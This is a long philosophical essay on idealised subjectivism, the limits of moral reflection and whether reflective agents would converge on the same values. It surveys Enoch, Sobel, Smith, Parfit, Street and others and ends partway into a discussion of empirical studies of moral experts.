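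Idealising lets a subjectivist say that people can be wrong about their own values. According to the blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), subjectivism without idealisation makes an act wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it. You could then never be mistaken, so moral progress would be impossible and reflection superfluous.

Idealising could correct several kinds of mistake. Some are purely factual. A pensioner might worry about the happiness of a woman he writes to online, not knowing that she is a simple computer program with no feelings. If he knew this, he would stop worrying.

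Another person thinks she must ruin an expensive coat if that is the only way to save a child drowning in a pond, but thinks she may buy such a coat even when the money could save a child abroad. She also believes the two cases have no morally important difference. These three beliefs are inconsistent, and on reflection she might decide that she has to send the money abroad. Finally, a man is pleased whenever his brother's business does badly, but wishes he weren't. If he became more like the person he wants to be, his spite would disappear.

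The last two corrections are less straightforward than the pensioner's. The woman with the coat could also become consistent by deciding that she may let the child in the pond drown. The spiteful man wants his brother to fail and wants not to want this, and someone has to explain why he should give up the first desire rather than the second. Most of us have no doubt which change would be an improvement, but we may be judging by our own values.

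### Why idealise at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked what entitles subjectivists to idealise. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery, because a working watch is a better guide to the time. But if the time depended on your watch, Enoch wrote, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and you would have no such reason to check the battery. A realist can therefore explain why people should reflect when they are calm and well informed, since they are more likely to notice what is valuable then. A subjectivist can't give this explanation, because on her view nothing is valuable until someone's attitudes make it so.

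Enoch thought this left subjectivists with a dilemma. They could say that a person's actual desires determine what is good for her, which would fit their aim of connecting her good to what moves her. But then it would be good for someone to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin. Appealing to idealised desires avoids such results, but it is ad hoc if that is the only reason for idealising.

A subjectivist might answer that idealising matches what people do, since we try to imagine an option more fully when we aren't sure about it. Enoch replies that we do this because we assume, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent facts about value for us to find. He allows that a subjectivist can instead admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer her theory as a replacement that keeps the best parts. Sobel points out that several leading subjectivists, including Brandt, Railton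 and Lewis, presented their theories in this spirit, so Enoch's concession is a large one.

Sobel's main reply is that subjectivists have had a good reason to idealise all along. Suppose a woman wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage as she imagines it, so her desire isn't really for the marriage she would get. Information makes a desire respond to what its object is actually like, and a subjectivist can prefer such desires without assuming that any object is worth having.

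He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They don't need a prior view about which flavour she ought to prefer. The independent fact they want her to get right is what each flavour is like for her, which is a non-evaluative fact.

Sobel also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point for a subjectivist. People don't usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. When you visit an unfamiliar town, you ask the locals where to eat, and it would be odd to reject their advice because you don't yet have the desires it would give you.

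Enoch's rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, repeats the objection that these theorists usually privilege some of our actual responses over others. A critic could similarly ask Sobel why being accurate about its object should give a desire more authority. Sobel can reply that wanting the thing itself just means wanting it as it really is, which seems a reasonable answer for ice cream and marriages.

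The answer covers much less of moral reflection. It explains the pensioner's mistake, but the spiteful man may have an accurate picture of his brother's misery and enjoy it for that reason, and the woman with the coat may know all the relevant facts about both children. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how different its roles can be. One role is removing false beliefs. Deciding which of a person's conflicting attitudes should take priority is a different role and needs its own defence.

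In *How to be a Subjectivist*, Sobel (2017) limits his reply to well-being and says that a sensible subjectivist won't try to ground morality in people's attitudes. He also requires the idealisation to be procedural, so it must not assume in advance that some objects deserve to be desired. This requirement still allows some silly procedures, such as consulting only the desires you have on Tuesdays or while wearing a hat. Sobel excludes these because they don't reveal what the person genuinely cares about. But if someone is torn between two things, there may be no definite fact about what they care about for a procedure to reveal.

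### Can one person know every life open to her?

To compare all her options accurately, the idealised person has to know what each would be like. Sobel doubted that this was possible. In his example, someone wants an accurate idea of all the first kisses she could have. After a few, she can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody. She could forget each kiss before the next and get all the memories back at the end, but she would then be comparing them as someone who remembers hundreds of kisses, and she might find each one quaint.

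Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that people take in information through their own personalities, which would differ from one life to another. A person has to find silence absorbing to appreciate a convent as a contented nun does, but may have to find it unbearable to appreciate a trading floor as a contented trader does. If no single person can do both, nobody can compare the two lives with full information. And if someone's personality changed enough to make the comparison possible, it is unclear why the original person should accept the changed person's verdict.

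According to Sobel, some subjectivists score each life separately, by how strong the person's desires in that life are and how far she satisfies them. Nobody then has to imagine both the nun's life and the trader's to compare them. This may work as a theory of well-being, but it leaves little role for reflection. Another problem is that a life would score extremely well if someone else trained the person to want, very intensely, whatever she was going to get.

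Even if one mind could hold all this information, it wouldn't be much like ours. A schoolteacher might, for example, meet a version of herself whose brain has grown to the size of a galaxy. This enlarged self knows everything she might have learned and has thought about all of it. It shows her the world it would most like to create, in which slowly growing crystals cover the planets and carry out a calculation it can't explain to her. It says the result is a little like music, though nobody would hear it and the crystals aren't conscious. She would prefer villages full of people who dance and eat well, but her enlarged self tells her that choosing the villages would be a terrible mistake.

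By hypothesis, the teacher would agree with her enlarged self if she went through the same changes, but it is hard to say whether that should persuade her now. The enlarged self may understand something very important to her that she can't yet grasp, or it may have gone wrong and become a different person with her memories. We wouldn't usually defer to an enlarged version of one of Conitzer's ants about what is good for ants. People may be different, since they can at least ask to be wiser, but a subjectivist still has to say which changes preserve the teacher's authority over her own values.

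### Who chooses the procedure?

A chess robot with a definite utility function would be easy to idealise. Its designers could give it more knowledge and check that its goal was still to play chess. But people's values are mixed up with their beliefs and habits, and a subjectivist hopes that idealising will separate them. She can't choose an idealising procedure by checking that it preserves a person's true values, because the procedure's result is supposed to determine what those values are.

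Someone might look for a procedure for reflection that is best whatever a person's attitudes are. Reflecting with full information is the most promising candidate, since the person would know every fact about the world. But Hume's followers think that such facts never determine what we should want for its own sake. If they are right, someone torn between loyalty and freedom may still be torn when she knows everything.

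The result could also depend on the order in which she learned it. Suppose she starts at 0 on a scale where positive numbers mean that she favours loyalty and negative ones that she favours freedom. An argument moves her 2 points in its direction if she is neutral or already leans that way, and 1 point if she leans against it. If she hears a case for loyalty and then an equally good case for freedom, she ends at

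0 + 2 − 1 = +1.

If she hears the same arguments in the opposite order, she ends at −1. She could notice that the order affected her conclusion and try to correct for it, but then she would have to decide how much weight each argument deserved, which is what she wanted to learn by reflecting.

Rawls's reflective equilibrium has a similar gap, because people can differ in how much weight they give to simple principles relative to judgements about cases. Physicists have reason to favour simplicity because simple theories have often turned out to be true. A subjectivist needs another reason to prefer simple values, since on her view there is no independent truth about value that simplicity might help her find.

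Letting people choose for themselves how to be idealised seems natural, but it may not settle what they should value. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition partly takes this approach, since it appeals to what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were. But people can be as divided about how to reflect as about anything else, and they can't use their preferred method to settle which method to prefer. Even a clear preference for one method is only one of a person's attitudes. Someone who favours strict consistency and then finds that it would make her give up caring about her parents might reasonably decide to be less consistent.

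This approach also makes a person infallible again, this time about how she should reflect. If an environmentalist ruler allows no argument against forests, that is the right way for him to reflect simply because he likes it. We want to reply that he wouldn't choose this method if he were wiser.

That reply appeals to his idealised attitudes, so it needs a procedure for idealising them. We could require that anyone who went through the procedure would endorse it afterwards, but this condition is very easy to meet. Suppose a sect isolates its recruits, keeps them short of sleep and teaches them that only isolated, tired people see clearly. At the end they will say that the training opened their eyes. An army could win the same endorsement for its training while teaching quite different values. A few years of open-minded study might fail the test, because some students would come out doubting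 that study was the best way to decide how to live.

More checking doesn't solve the problem. We could require ten copies of the person to think about each step for a thousand years before she takes it, but a hundred copies and a million years would be safer, and another team could check their work. In practice, we stop when more checking isn't worth the time and effort. Idealising subjectivists can't stop for that reason, because they need the one procedure whose result *is* the truth about a person's values, not a good enough estimate of some further truth, and they could apparently improve any procedure they name.

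### Telling insight from mind-hacking

A list of methods that count as brainwashing might exclude an extreme case like the sect, but perhaps not a financier's memoir that contains no lies or mistakes in logic and still reliably turns kind readers into people who care only about themselves. If you learned beforehand that the memoir would do this to you, you would probably see it as a trap, but after reading it you would think you had escaped from years of sentimentality. Full information presumably includes the contents of the memoir, so your idealised self has read it.

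A plausible but imperfect test is whether the method would have worked with any message. If a speaker could have talked you into the opposite view just as easily, you have reason to distrust his method. The same test would count against your love for your family, since you would have loved a different family if you had grown up in it, yet few of us regard that love as the result of manipulation. The test also fails to catch the memoir, which might work only because of what it says, since its author couldn't convert readers to Buddhism by changing a few words.

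Mill's test doesn't help with a machine that produces pure bliss. Suppose everyone who tries it decides that time in the machine is the best thing in life. They know life both inside and outside the machine, so they seem to be competent judges. They may have learned how good bliss is, or they may just have acquired an addiction that they endorse, like Frankfurt's willing addict. Sobel's ice-cream testers could vary the order in which people experience the two lives, but everyone might come to prefer the machine whichever came first. And if the order did matter, the testers couldn't tell which order distorted people's values and which revealed them.

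A realist can at least say that insight brings people closer to the truth about value, while mind-hacking changes their minds in ways that have nothing to do with it. But she may find it just as hard to tell which has happened in a particular case. A subjectivist can still object to lies, threats and exhaustion when the person herself objects to them, as most people do. That objection applies to the sect's methods, but probably not to the memoir's.

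### Stopping in the wrong place

In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong described a related flaw in how reflection ends. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium stops when she no longer feels any urge to change her morality, so she has judged it by its own standards. This stopping rule doesn't require her final values to resemble her original ones. We know only that the result is stable, and it might be horrible, like the bigot's equilibrium.

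Armstrong called the stopping rule self-referential and argued that mistakes make this problem worse. Suppose someone is trying to reconcile her belief in preserving human cultures with her belief in individual freedom. Balancing the two is difficult, and she could end the difficulty at any point by dropping one. Her morality would then give her no reason to restore the dropped belief, so it would be unlikely to come back. Random mistakes are therefore more likely to make reflection stop too soon than to keep it going.

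For illustration, imagine that someone has five values, and that in each round of reflection she has a 1% chance of mistakenly dropping any given one. If she never recovers a value, the chance that she still has all five after 100 rounds is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1%. If instead she has a 10% chance in each round of recovering a value she has lost, she will have any given value about 91% of the time in the long run, and all five about 62% of the time. Making fewer mistakes helps, but so does keeping something that can remind her of what she has dropped, such as old diaries or friends who disagree with her.

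Some values may disappear even though they don't conflict with anything. A reader who commented on the post observed that most Westerners no longer value honouring their ancestors, although doing so fits fairly well with their other values. People may have let this value go because honouring ancestors takes effort and the dead can't object to being neglected.

Armstrong listed four kinds of remedy: preventing errors, specifying the right values in advance, staying close to the starting point, and working out what bad end points have in common in order to avoid them. Specifying the right values in advance would make the reflection unnecessary. Staying close to the starting point protects decent people, but it would also prevent a slave-owner from learning much.

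In the comments, a reader suggested a rule that reflection must not make a morality less complex, and Armstrong recalled having proposed something similar. Another reader pointed out that this rule could block a clear moral improvement. If someone recognises one set of duties to people of her own race and another to everyone else, the rule would stop her from dropping the distinction, because treating everyone alike would make her morality simpler.

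### Doing without a single answer

A subjectivist could accept that there is often no fact about exactly what a person's idealised self would value. The word "bald" is vague, but some men are definitely bald. Similarly, it could be definite that the pensioner shouldn't worry about a computer program, even if nothing settles whether he should care more about music or mathematics.

How much vagueness we can tolerate depends on what we want to decide. Someone choosing between two decent careers may be happy to learn that neither would be a mistake. But suppose some of a ruler's idealised selves would fill the galaxy with crystals, some would fill it with happy villagers, and some would leave it empty. If nothing makes one of these selves the right one to follow, reflection hasn't settled what he should do with the galaxy.

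He could still look for patterns in the results. Suppose 100 fairly sensible procedures produce 100 idealised selves, of which 40 favour villages, 35 crystals and 25 emptiness, while 99 would be appalled by torture for fun. He would have a strong reason not to torture anyone, but much less guidance about what to build. Looking for such patterns seems the most useful reply for people whose values are already fairly humane. But the numbers depend on which procedures he counts as sensible. He can produce any majority he likes by including enough sects and armies among the procedures, and he has to use some of his present values to exclude them.

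It would help if the person changed in small steps and approved each one before taking it. She might begin by getting some sleep, then spend a year thinking and talking to people who disagree with her. This is better than self-ratification because the person approving each change hasn't yet undergone it. A recruit who knew the sect's methods, for example, would probably refuse them. However, she will soon run out of uncontroversial steps and have to decide whether to read the financier's memoir. A long series of small changes could still lead her to values that would have horrified her at the start.

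The most modest reply is to treat idealised selves as advisers. They can tell the schoolteacher what they would choose and how they came to want it, but their wanting it doesn't make it right for her. She has to decide which of them to listen to, and in doing so she partly decides what sort of person to be. This removes the circularity, because she can take advice into account without first having a perfect procedure. It also suits someone who doesn't know whether realism is true, since careful reflection is probably her best chance of finding moral truths if there are any.

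If there aren't any, the reply loses much of what idealising was supposed to provide. The pensioner is still wrong about his correspondent, and the schoolteacher can still make mistakes about how to get what she wants. But suppose the ruler's idealised selves all tell him to stop building monuments. If he understands their reasons, and nothing else he now cares about gives him a reason to stop, he makes no mistake by ordering another one.

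## Would different agents who reflect reach the same values?

Some philosophers think that anyone who reasoned well enough would end up with the same values. On their view, if the ruler understood every reason against his monuments and still ordered another one, he must have made a mistake. If they are right, it hardly matters whether a landowner, a monk or a general wins power, as long as the winner reflects.

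### Why reflection might bring people together

Many moral disagreements are really about facts. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from errors in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. Wise advisers could correct many of these mistakes, and if little else divides us, reflection should lead most of us to similar values.

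But people can agree about the facts, reason without errors and apparently still want different things. The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that full rationality would remove these differences. On his analysis, to call something desirable is to say that all fully rational agents would want it. A fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones. She also deliberates correctly, which includes imagining her options vividly and making her desires coherent.

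In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains that he wanted an objective morality, so he needed every *possible* rational agent to converge, not only the people who actually exist. If everyone alive wanted only to maximize the pleasure in the world, they would all agree, but people in another possible world might all want something else, and morality would then differ between the two worlds.

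Smith expected people who reflect to come to want the same things because rational people's desires follow their beliefs about what is desirable, and those beliefs respond to argument. If a farmer becomes convinced that his pigs' suffering matters as much as his dog's, he should start wanting to spare the pigs. Smith thought that better arguments and the decline of religion would gradually bring people's beliefs together, and their desires too. Moral argument already tends to produce agreement, which he took as evidence that people were discovering the same truths.

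Derek Parfit also hoped that people's moral beliefs would converge. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that non-religious ethics was too young for anyone to predict whether we would all agree about it, as we do about mathematics. In *On What Matters* (2011), he was more confident, claiming that we would have similar moral beliefs if we all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He accepted that if people still disagreed deeply in those conditions, it would be hard to believe that anyone can recognise moral truths by intuition.

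A claim like Parfit's could become trivial if disagreement is the only evidence that someone's view is distorted, because everyone with an undistorted view would then agree by definition. Parfit needs some other way to identify distortion.

The blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends Smith by comparing ethics with what we can know by thought alone, such as mathematics. On one account, a claim of this kind is true if we would all converge on it after making our beliefs as informed, coherent and unified as possible. Smith says much the same about desires, and the post concludes that convergence is just as likely in both cases. However, when two people give different answers to a sum, at least one of them has made an error and can find it, whereas one person can want monuments and another villages without either being mistaken.

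### Rational agents who want different things

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argued that Smith had not given good reasons to expect convergence, and began by asking what would count as convergence. If you and I both want you to have the bigger slice of cake, we want the same outcome. If we each want the bigger slice for ourselves, our desires have the same content in a second sense, but they conflict. Smith meant convergence in the second sense, so perfectly rational egoists would count as converging. The argument that reflection leads to good outcomes requires the stronger condition that people agree about what should happen.

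It also matters how specific the agreement is. Perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life, but they could still disagree about what to do with a galaxy.

Smith accepted that rational people would still have different tastes in drinks. He treated a taste as part of someone's circumstances, so we can all agree that a person who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. Sobel replied that people also have ideals, and used an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show how ideals differ from tastes. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to enjoy cruelty.

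Smith's full convergence requires rational agents to agree about which of their preferences are ideals, and to share those ideals. People don't even agree about whether dressing fashionably is a taste or an ideal. The ruler won't mind losing his love of monuments if it is only a taste, but if it is an ideal, he will want them built even in a future where nobody, including himself, enjoys them.

Sobel also rejected Smith's claim that nobody would have reasons to do anything if rational agents didn't converge. If you like chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, you have a reason to choose it, whatever other rational agents want. Lenman, in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, similarly argued that people can take their moral commitments seriously without expecting all rational agents to share them.

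Sobel objected to Smith's evidence from moral argument, pointing out that people often came to agree because of force, religious authority or a shared upbringing. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the church's president said he had received a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Someone who saw only the final agreement might think that reflection had produced it. To support Smith, we would need several cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

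#### Ideally coherent eccentrics

The philosopher Sharon Street's "ideally coherent eccentrics" are imaginary people who have bizarre values but make no mistake by their own standards. Sobel mentions three from other philosophers' work: a man who doesn't care about his future agony even after ideal deliberation, a man who wants to count blades of grass, and an anorexic who can't stand being plump enough to stay alive. If the grass-counter knows all the facts, has vividly imagined friendship and music, and has no conflicting desires, it is hard to see how further reflection could make him stop counting.

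Street thinks such a person has reason to live as he wants. Many people find this incredible, and infer that some things matter regardless of what anyone wants. But even if they are right and the grass-counter is wasting his life, he will keep counting, because nothing he cares about gives him a way to discover his mistake. So the example counts against convergence whether or not realism is true.

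The grass-counter example is most convincing when applied to possible agents in general. Real people have many desires, and a real grass-counter would probably get lonely or bored. But the imaginary chess robot closely resembles the grass-counter in the example.

#### Smith changes his mind

Smith now thinks his defence of convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names echo those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises carefully and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, which roughly means Shcanlon judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Smith can't say which of them reasoned badly without first assuming which values are right, and he had meant to use convergence to find that out. In 1994 he had blamed such disagreements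 on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he couldn't define these faults without making the same assumption.

Smith hopes to do better by starting from what it is to be an agent. He thinks we can rank agents by how well they know the world and satisfy their desires in it, much as we can rank parasites by how well they feed off their hosts. He argues that this leads to moral requirements on every reflective agent. But the chess robot could be superb at learning about the world and getting what it wants, so Smith has to show that an ideal agent would also care about others, and that an agent who doesn't care about being ideal has a reason to become so.

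### What human agreement would prove

Even if all humans converged on the same values, this might be because they evolved from the same ancestors. Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A species like this might agree completely about that duty after reflecting together for a million years.

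In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street used evolution to challenge moral realism. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, people who cared about their children left more descendants than people who didn't. Street asked realists how this influence relates to the independent moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, our values could be near the truth only by an extraordinary coincidence. If evolution instead favoured people who could detect moral truths, realists have to explain how detecting them helped people reproduce. A simpler explanation is that people value caring for their children because it helped more children survive, whether or not it is good.

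Enoch, the critic of idealisation, is a realist, and he replied in *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism* (2010). He assumed that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution led our ancestors to value things that helped them survive, so many of the things they valued would be good too. Their values would then be roughly right even though nobody had detected a moral truth.

One objection is that Enoch assumes survival is good, which is a moral claim, when Street has challenged our right to trust any moral claim. Realists can reasonably reply that we always have to start from some beliefs, and that we can't prove our eyes are reliable without using them either. A more important limit is that Enoch's explanation covers only values closely related to survival. It gives us little reason to trust our intuitions about what kinds of digital mind to create, since our ancestors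 never faced that choice.

### Alien truths and free parameters

Forethought has doubts about convergence whether moral realism or subjectivism is true. Under realism, moral truth may be too alien to motivate people. Under subjectivism, people's idealised selves could differ on too many details for them to converge.

Even if moral realism is true, agents who reflect might not all accept the moral truth, because it might require them to give up their friends or stop favouring their children. Strangeness alone doesn't always stop people from accepting a truth. Physicists all over the world accept quantum mechanics, which is very strange, but accepting it doesn't require them to do either of these things.

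How alien moral truth would be also depends on how we could come to know it. If Enoch's reply to Street is right, our evolved values are already fairly close to the truth about some things, so those truths shouldn't seem alien to us. If moral truth has nothing to do with our evolved values, a realist has to explain how anyone would find it. The most worrying possibility is probably that good arguments lead from familiar values to conclusions that most people hate.

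#### Two utilitarians and a galaxy

Subjectivism has a different problem. Suppose two people reflect and both become classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. Forethought thinks this is "not close to enough convergence" for them to agree about the future, because they also have to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. One might want to fill a galaxy with a few enormous minds that are always calm, and the other with trillions of small minds that have short bursts of joy.

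Forethought calls questions like these "free parameters". Better engineering can't answer them, because engineers need to know what to produce before they can produce it efficiently. Parfit observed that the pleasures of satisfying a thirst, listening to music, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that your child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If so, asking for "the most pleasure" doesn't specify what to maximise. Forethought also expects a few kinds of experience to produce far more value from the same resources than all the others, with most kinds producing less than half as much as the best. Each utilitarian might then see the other's galaxy as mostly wasted.

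People who aren't utilitarians have even more to settle. They have to decide what makes a life go well, whether anything besides welfare matters, and how to trade one good off against another. They also have to choose an idealising procedure. Suppose that two people must answer 20 such questions, and that on each they have an independent 90% chance of agreeing. The chance that they agree on all of them is

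0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12%. The answers probably aren't independent, since someone who favours simple theories will favour them throughout, and some disagreements won't matter much. But two people can agree about most things and still be unlikely to agree about everything.

#### Could experience settle it?

According to Forethought, many people value experiences that don't attract them, such as leaving their comfort zone. People also value intense exercise and sad films, which others can find aversive. Forethought is replying to the suggestion that, since everybody prefers attractive experiences to aversive ones, the two utilitarians should produce whatever experiences minds are most strongly drawn to.

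A more ambitious reply is that goodness is a quality of experiences, and that we notice it directly when we have them. Forethought calls this meta-ethical hedonism and compares it to a common view of pain. It is hard to imagine being in intense pain without thinking that you are, and perhaps feeling something good similarly inclines you to believe that it is good. If so, the utilitarians could try each other's favourite experiences and compare them. Aliens and conscious AI systems could do the same, so even agents who started with almost nothing in common might move toward the same values.

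Forethought thinks the view has some merit but shouldn't make anyone confident. One problem is that the best experiences may be too alien for us to have, just as a bat can't know what it is like to be a human without ceasing to be a bat. It may also be hard to tell insight from addiction, as with the bliss machine. And an experience can seem very good while you have it without your knowing whether it is better than one you had last year. The view also can't help an agent that has no experiences, such as a chess robot.

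Some of Forethought's commenters expected that, after reflecting, they would want other people, particularly those like their present selves, to get what they want. Forethought compares this to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. Enough reflection may change both the commenters and those other people beyond recognition.

### A model of two people reflecting

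We can represent someone's values as a point on a flat surface and reflection as a walk across it. Suppose two people start at the same point, and each takes steps of length 1 in random directions. If the directions are independent, the typical distance between them after n steps (the square root of the average squared distance) is

√(2n),

which is about 141 after 10,000 steps. Forethought uses a model of this kind to show why reflection might drive people apart.

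Now suppose that something draws both people towards the same point. Before each step, their distance from it shrinks by 10%. If G is the average squared distance between the two people, each round changes it to

0.81G + 2,

where 0.81 is 0.9 squared and the 2 comes from their new steps. G stops growing when it reaches 2/0.19, or about 10.5, so the typical distance levels off near 3.2, however long they continue.

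Even a pull that shrinks each person's distance from the shared point by only 0.1% per step leaves them about 32 apart rather than 141. But the pull has to work in every direction. If a 10% pull acts only from north to south, they drift freely from east to west and are about 100 apart after 10,000 steps. Similarly, good arguments might bring everyone to agree that suffering is bad while their views on which pleasures are best keep drifting. The pull must also be towards the same point for everyone. If two people are drawn to points that are 50 apart, both can reach very stable values and stay about 50 apart.

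Optimists and pessimists about convergence disagree about whether anything draws reflective agents toward the same values. Smith and Parfit thought that good reasons do, and meta-ethical hedonists think that good experiences do. Street's eccentrics suggest that coherence and factual knowledge are not enough to make agents in general converge. Social pressure could also produce convergence, but on whatever the majority or the powerful happened to favour.

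We can learn little about who is right from how much people agree today, because they have reflected so little. After ten steps, the two people would typically be 4.5 apart without any pull and 3.0 apart with a 10% pull. That difference is hard to detect when nobody knows how long a step is, and the effect of a 0.1% pull would be practically undetectable.

People may also drift apart faster than the model predicts, because their steps may not be random. Forethought notes that two people who set off from the same spot will still be close after 10 metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles. If their straight paths differ by one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 2.8 kilometres apart after 100 miles. Two people who consistently give slightly different weights to simplicity could diverge like this.

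### All minds, all humans or people like us?

A pull might work on some agents and not others. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai listed possibilities that he found plausible without choosing between them:

1. There are facts about what everyone should value. Most intelligent beings discover them and end up with similar preferences.
2. There are such facts, and most intelligent beings are moved by them, but only in part. They end up sharing some moral values and keeping other values of their own.
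3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there is a right way to turn confused emotions, drives and intuitions into consistent preferences.
4. There is no right way to do that, but each person's reflection still leads her to one stable result.
5. Even one person's reflection could end in very different places, depending on the order in which she hears the arguments or whether she drank a cup of coffee first.
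6. There are no facts about what anyone should value or even about what is rational.

Only the first two possibilities give us reason to expect convergence among nearly all minds. If Dai's third possibility is correct, people could all use the right method and still end up with different values, because they started with different emotions and intuitions. Humans might nevertheless reach similar values, since their emotions and intuitions are so alike. A commenter on the post likewise suggested that most humans might share preferences once they became consistent, even though intelligent beings in general wouldn't. If the fifth possibility is correct, even the same ruler might reach different values if he reflected twice.

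Forethought thinks convergence among humans but not with aliens or AI systems is less likely than either broad convergence or hardly any, at least if only a narrow range of futures is nearly as good as possible. Many people find this human-only convergence the most natural outcome, but shared human preferences seem too vague to lead different people to exactly the same answers. Something about the world itself, such as a much better argument for the correct view, could do that, but it would probably also lead other reasoning beings to the same answers.

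The claim that people who reflect would reach different values seems right about details such as which pleasures to maximise. It is less convincing if we only want a world without hunger or torture. Almost all humans hate pain and care about somebody, and that could be enough for them to converge on such a world, though a paperclip maximiser would not.

The best evidence for convergence concerns an even narrower group, people who start with similar values. As Sobel pointed out, people who share words such as "cruel" and "generous" already agree about a lot, and arguing may only help them notice that agreement. Two people from the same town and church might settle most of their disagreements by talking. That would be some evidence that people with similar starting values converge, but much weaker evidence that a monk and a general from different civilisations would, and hardly any evidence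 that an alien would come to share our values.

#### How wide is the basin?

Dai asked a related question in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a process leads to the same end point, just as rain falling anywhere in a valley reaches the same river. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued that an AI system can be safe without understanding its overseer's preferences perfectly, because a system that understands them fairly well will know that the overseer wants it to understand them better, and so will accept correction.

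Dai replied that the overseer may be wrong about her own values. She might give too much weight to a current ideology, refuse to hear arguments against her moral beliefs, or damage her judgement with an exotic new experience. A perfectly helpful AI system would then help someone with distorted values. For this to end well, human values must also lie in a broad basin, so that she and her AI system can correct her mistakes.

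A reader guessed that agents could start out very different in some ways and still reach the same values, but that small differences in other ways would stop them from converging. He also thought that people who reason carefully might remove mistakes faster than they make new ones. He considered this fairly likely because broad principles of good thinking are harder to get wrong than particular values.

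It depends on whether mistakes make people worse at finding other mistakes. Suppose someone makes two new mistakes in each round of reflection. While she has fewer than 30, she finds and corrects 10% of them per round. Once she has 30 or more, she becomes dogmatic and corrects only 2%. If she starts with 29 mistakes, she will fall towards 20, where she corrects two per round and makes two. If she starts with 31, she will rise towards 100. Two people who began with almost the same values would end up with very different ones, and neither would notice anything wrong with the way she reflected.

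Reflection may also have several stable outcomes. Another reader noted that people would be shaping their AI systems while those systems shaped the society people grew up in. He thought it would be astonishing if such a process could have only one stable outcome after several generations. People might end up with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres even if every step looked reasonable to those who took it.

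Finally, someone can correct all her mistakes without coming to share anyone else's values. If the grass-counter really makes no mistakes, further reflection would leave his values as they are, different from everyone else's.

### Why small differences grow

People with very different moral views can cooperate today partly because they want the same things first. Hedonists think only pleasant experience is good for people, while preference theorists think people are better off when they get what they want. Both want to cure diseases, because illness is unpleasant and stops people from doing what they want. Forethought expects this agreement to break down once people have cured diseases and can redesign minds. A hedonist might then favor beings in uniform bliss with hardly any desires, while a preference theorist might think such lives almost worthless.

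Suppose that curing all diseases takes 10 units of resources and is worth 100 on both views. After that, each unit the hedonist spends on bliss is worth 1 to him but only 0.01 to the preference theorist, who could get 1 by spending it her way. If the hedonist controls 12 units, his plan is worth 100.02 to her and her own would be worth 102. She gets 98% of the value of her own plan, so she has little reason to complain. If he controls a million units, his plan is worth about 10,100 to her and her own about 1,000,090, so she gets only 1%, even though neither of them has changed their values.

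Their values might well change, though. Forethought expects some people to stay basically human while others enhance their bodies or copy their minds into computers and redesign them. It also expects people to take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities. Two sisters who agree about nearly everything today could become beings who don't share the same emotions. In the random-walk model, this would be like taking longer steps. If each step were ten times as long, the same 10% pull would leave the sisters about 32 units apart instead of 3.2.

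## What happens when people reflect on moral questions?

Whether anything draws reflective people toward the same values is partly an empirical question. Psychologists and philosophers have studied reflection lasting from a minute to a whole career, but nobody has observed a person reflecting for centuries or with superhuman help.

Researchers have studied several possible effects of moral reflection. They can ask people to think again before answering, to see whether reflection changes their judgements and whether it protects them from irrelevant influences such as the wording of a question. They can check records of what people buy, or how often they vote, to see whether it changes their conduct. They can also bring together people who disagree to see whether they end up closer. But to show that any of these changes improved people's values, researchers would first have to say which values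 are better.

### Do experts on ethics give steadier answers?

Professional philosophers have spent more time than almost anyone thinking about moral questions. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it. If they are right, irrelevant details should influence philosophers' moral judgments less than other people's.

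One such detail is the order in which people consider two examples. Suppose a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you act. In a case called Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path. People who consider Switch first often find it acceptable and then condemn Push. Those who start with Push also condemn it, but then tend to judge Switch more harshly.

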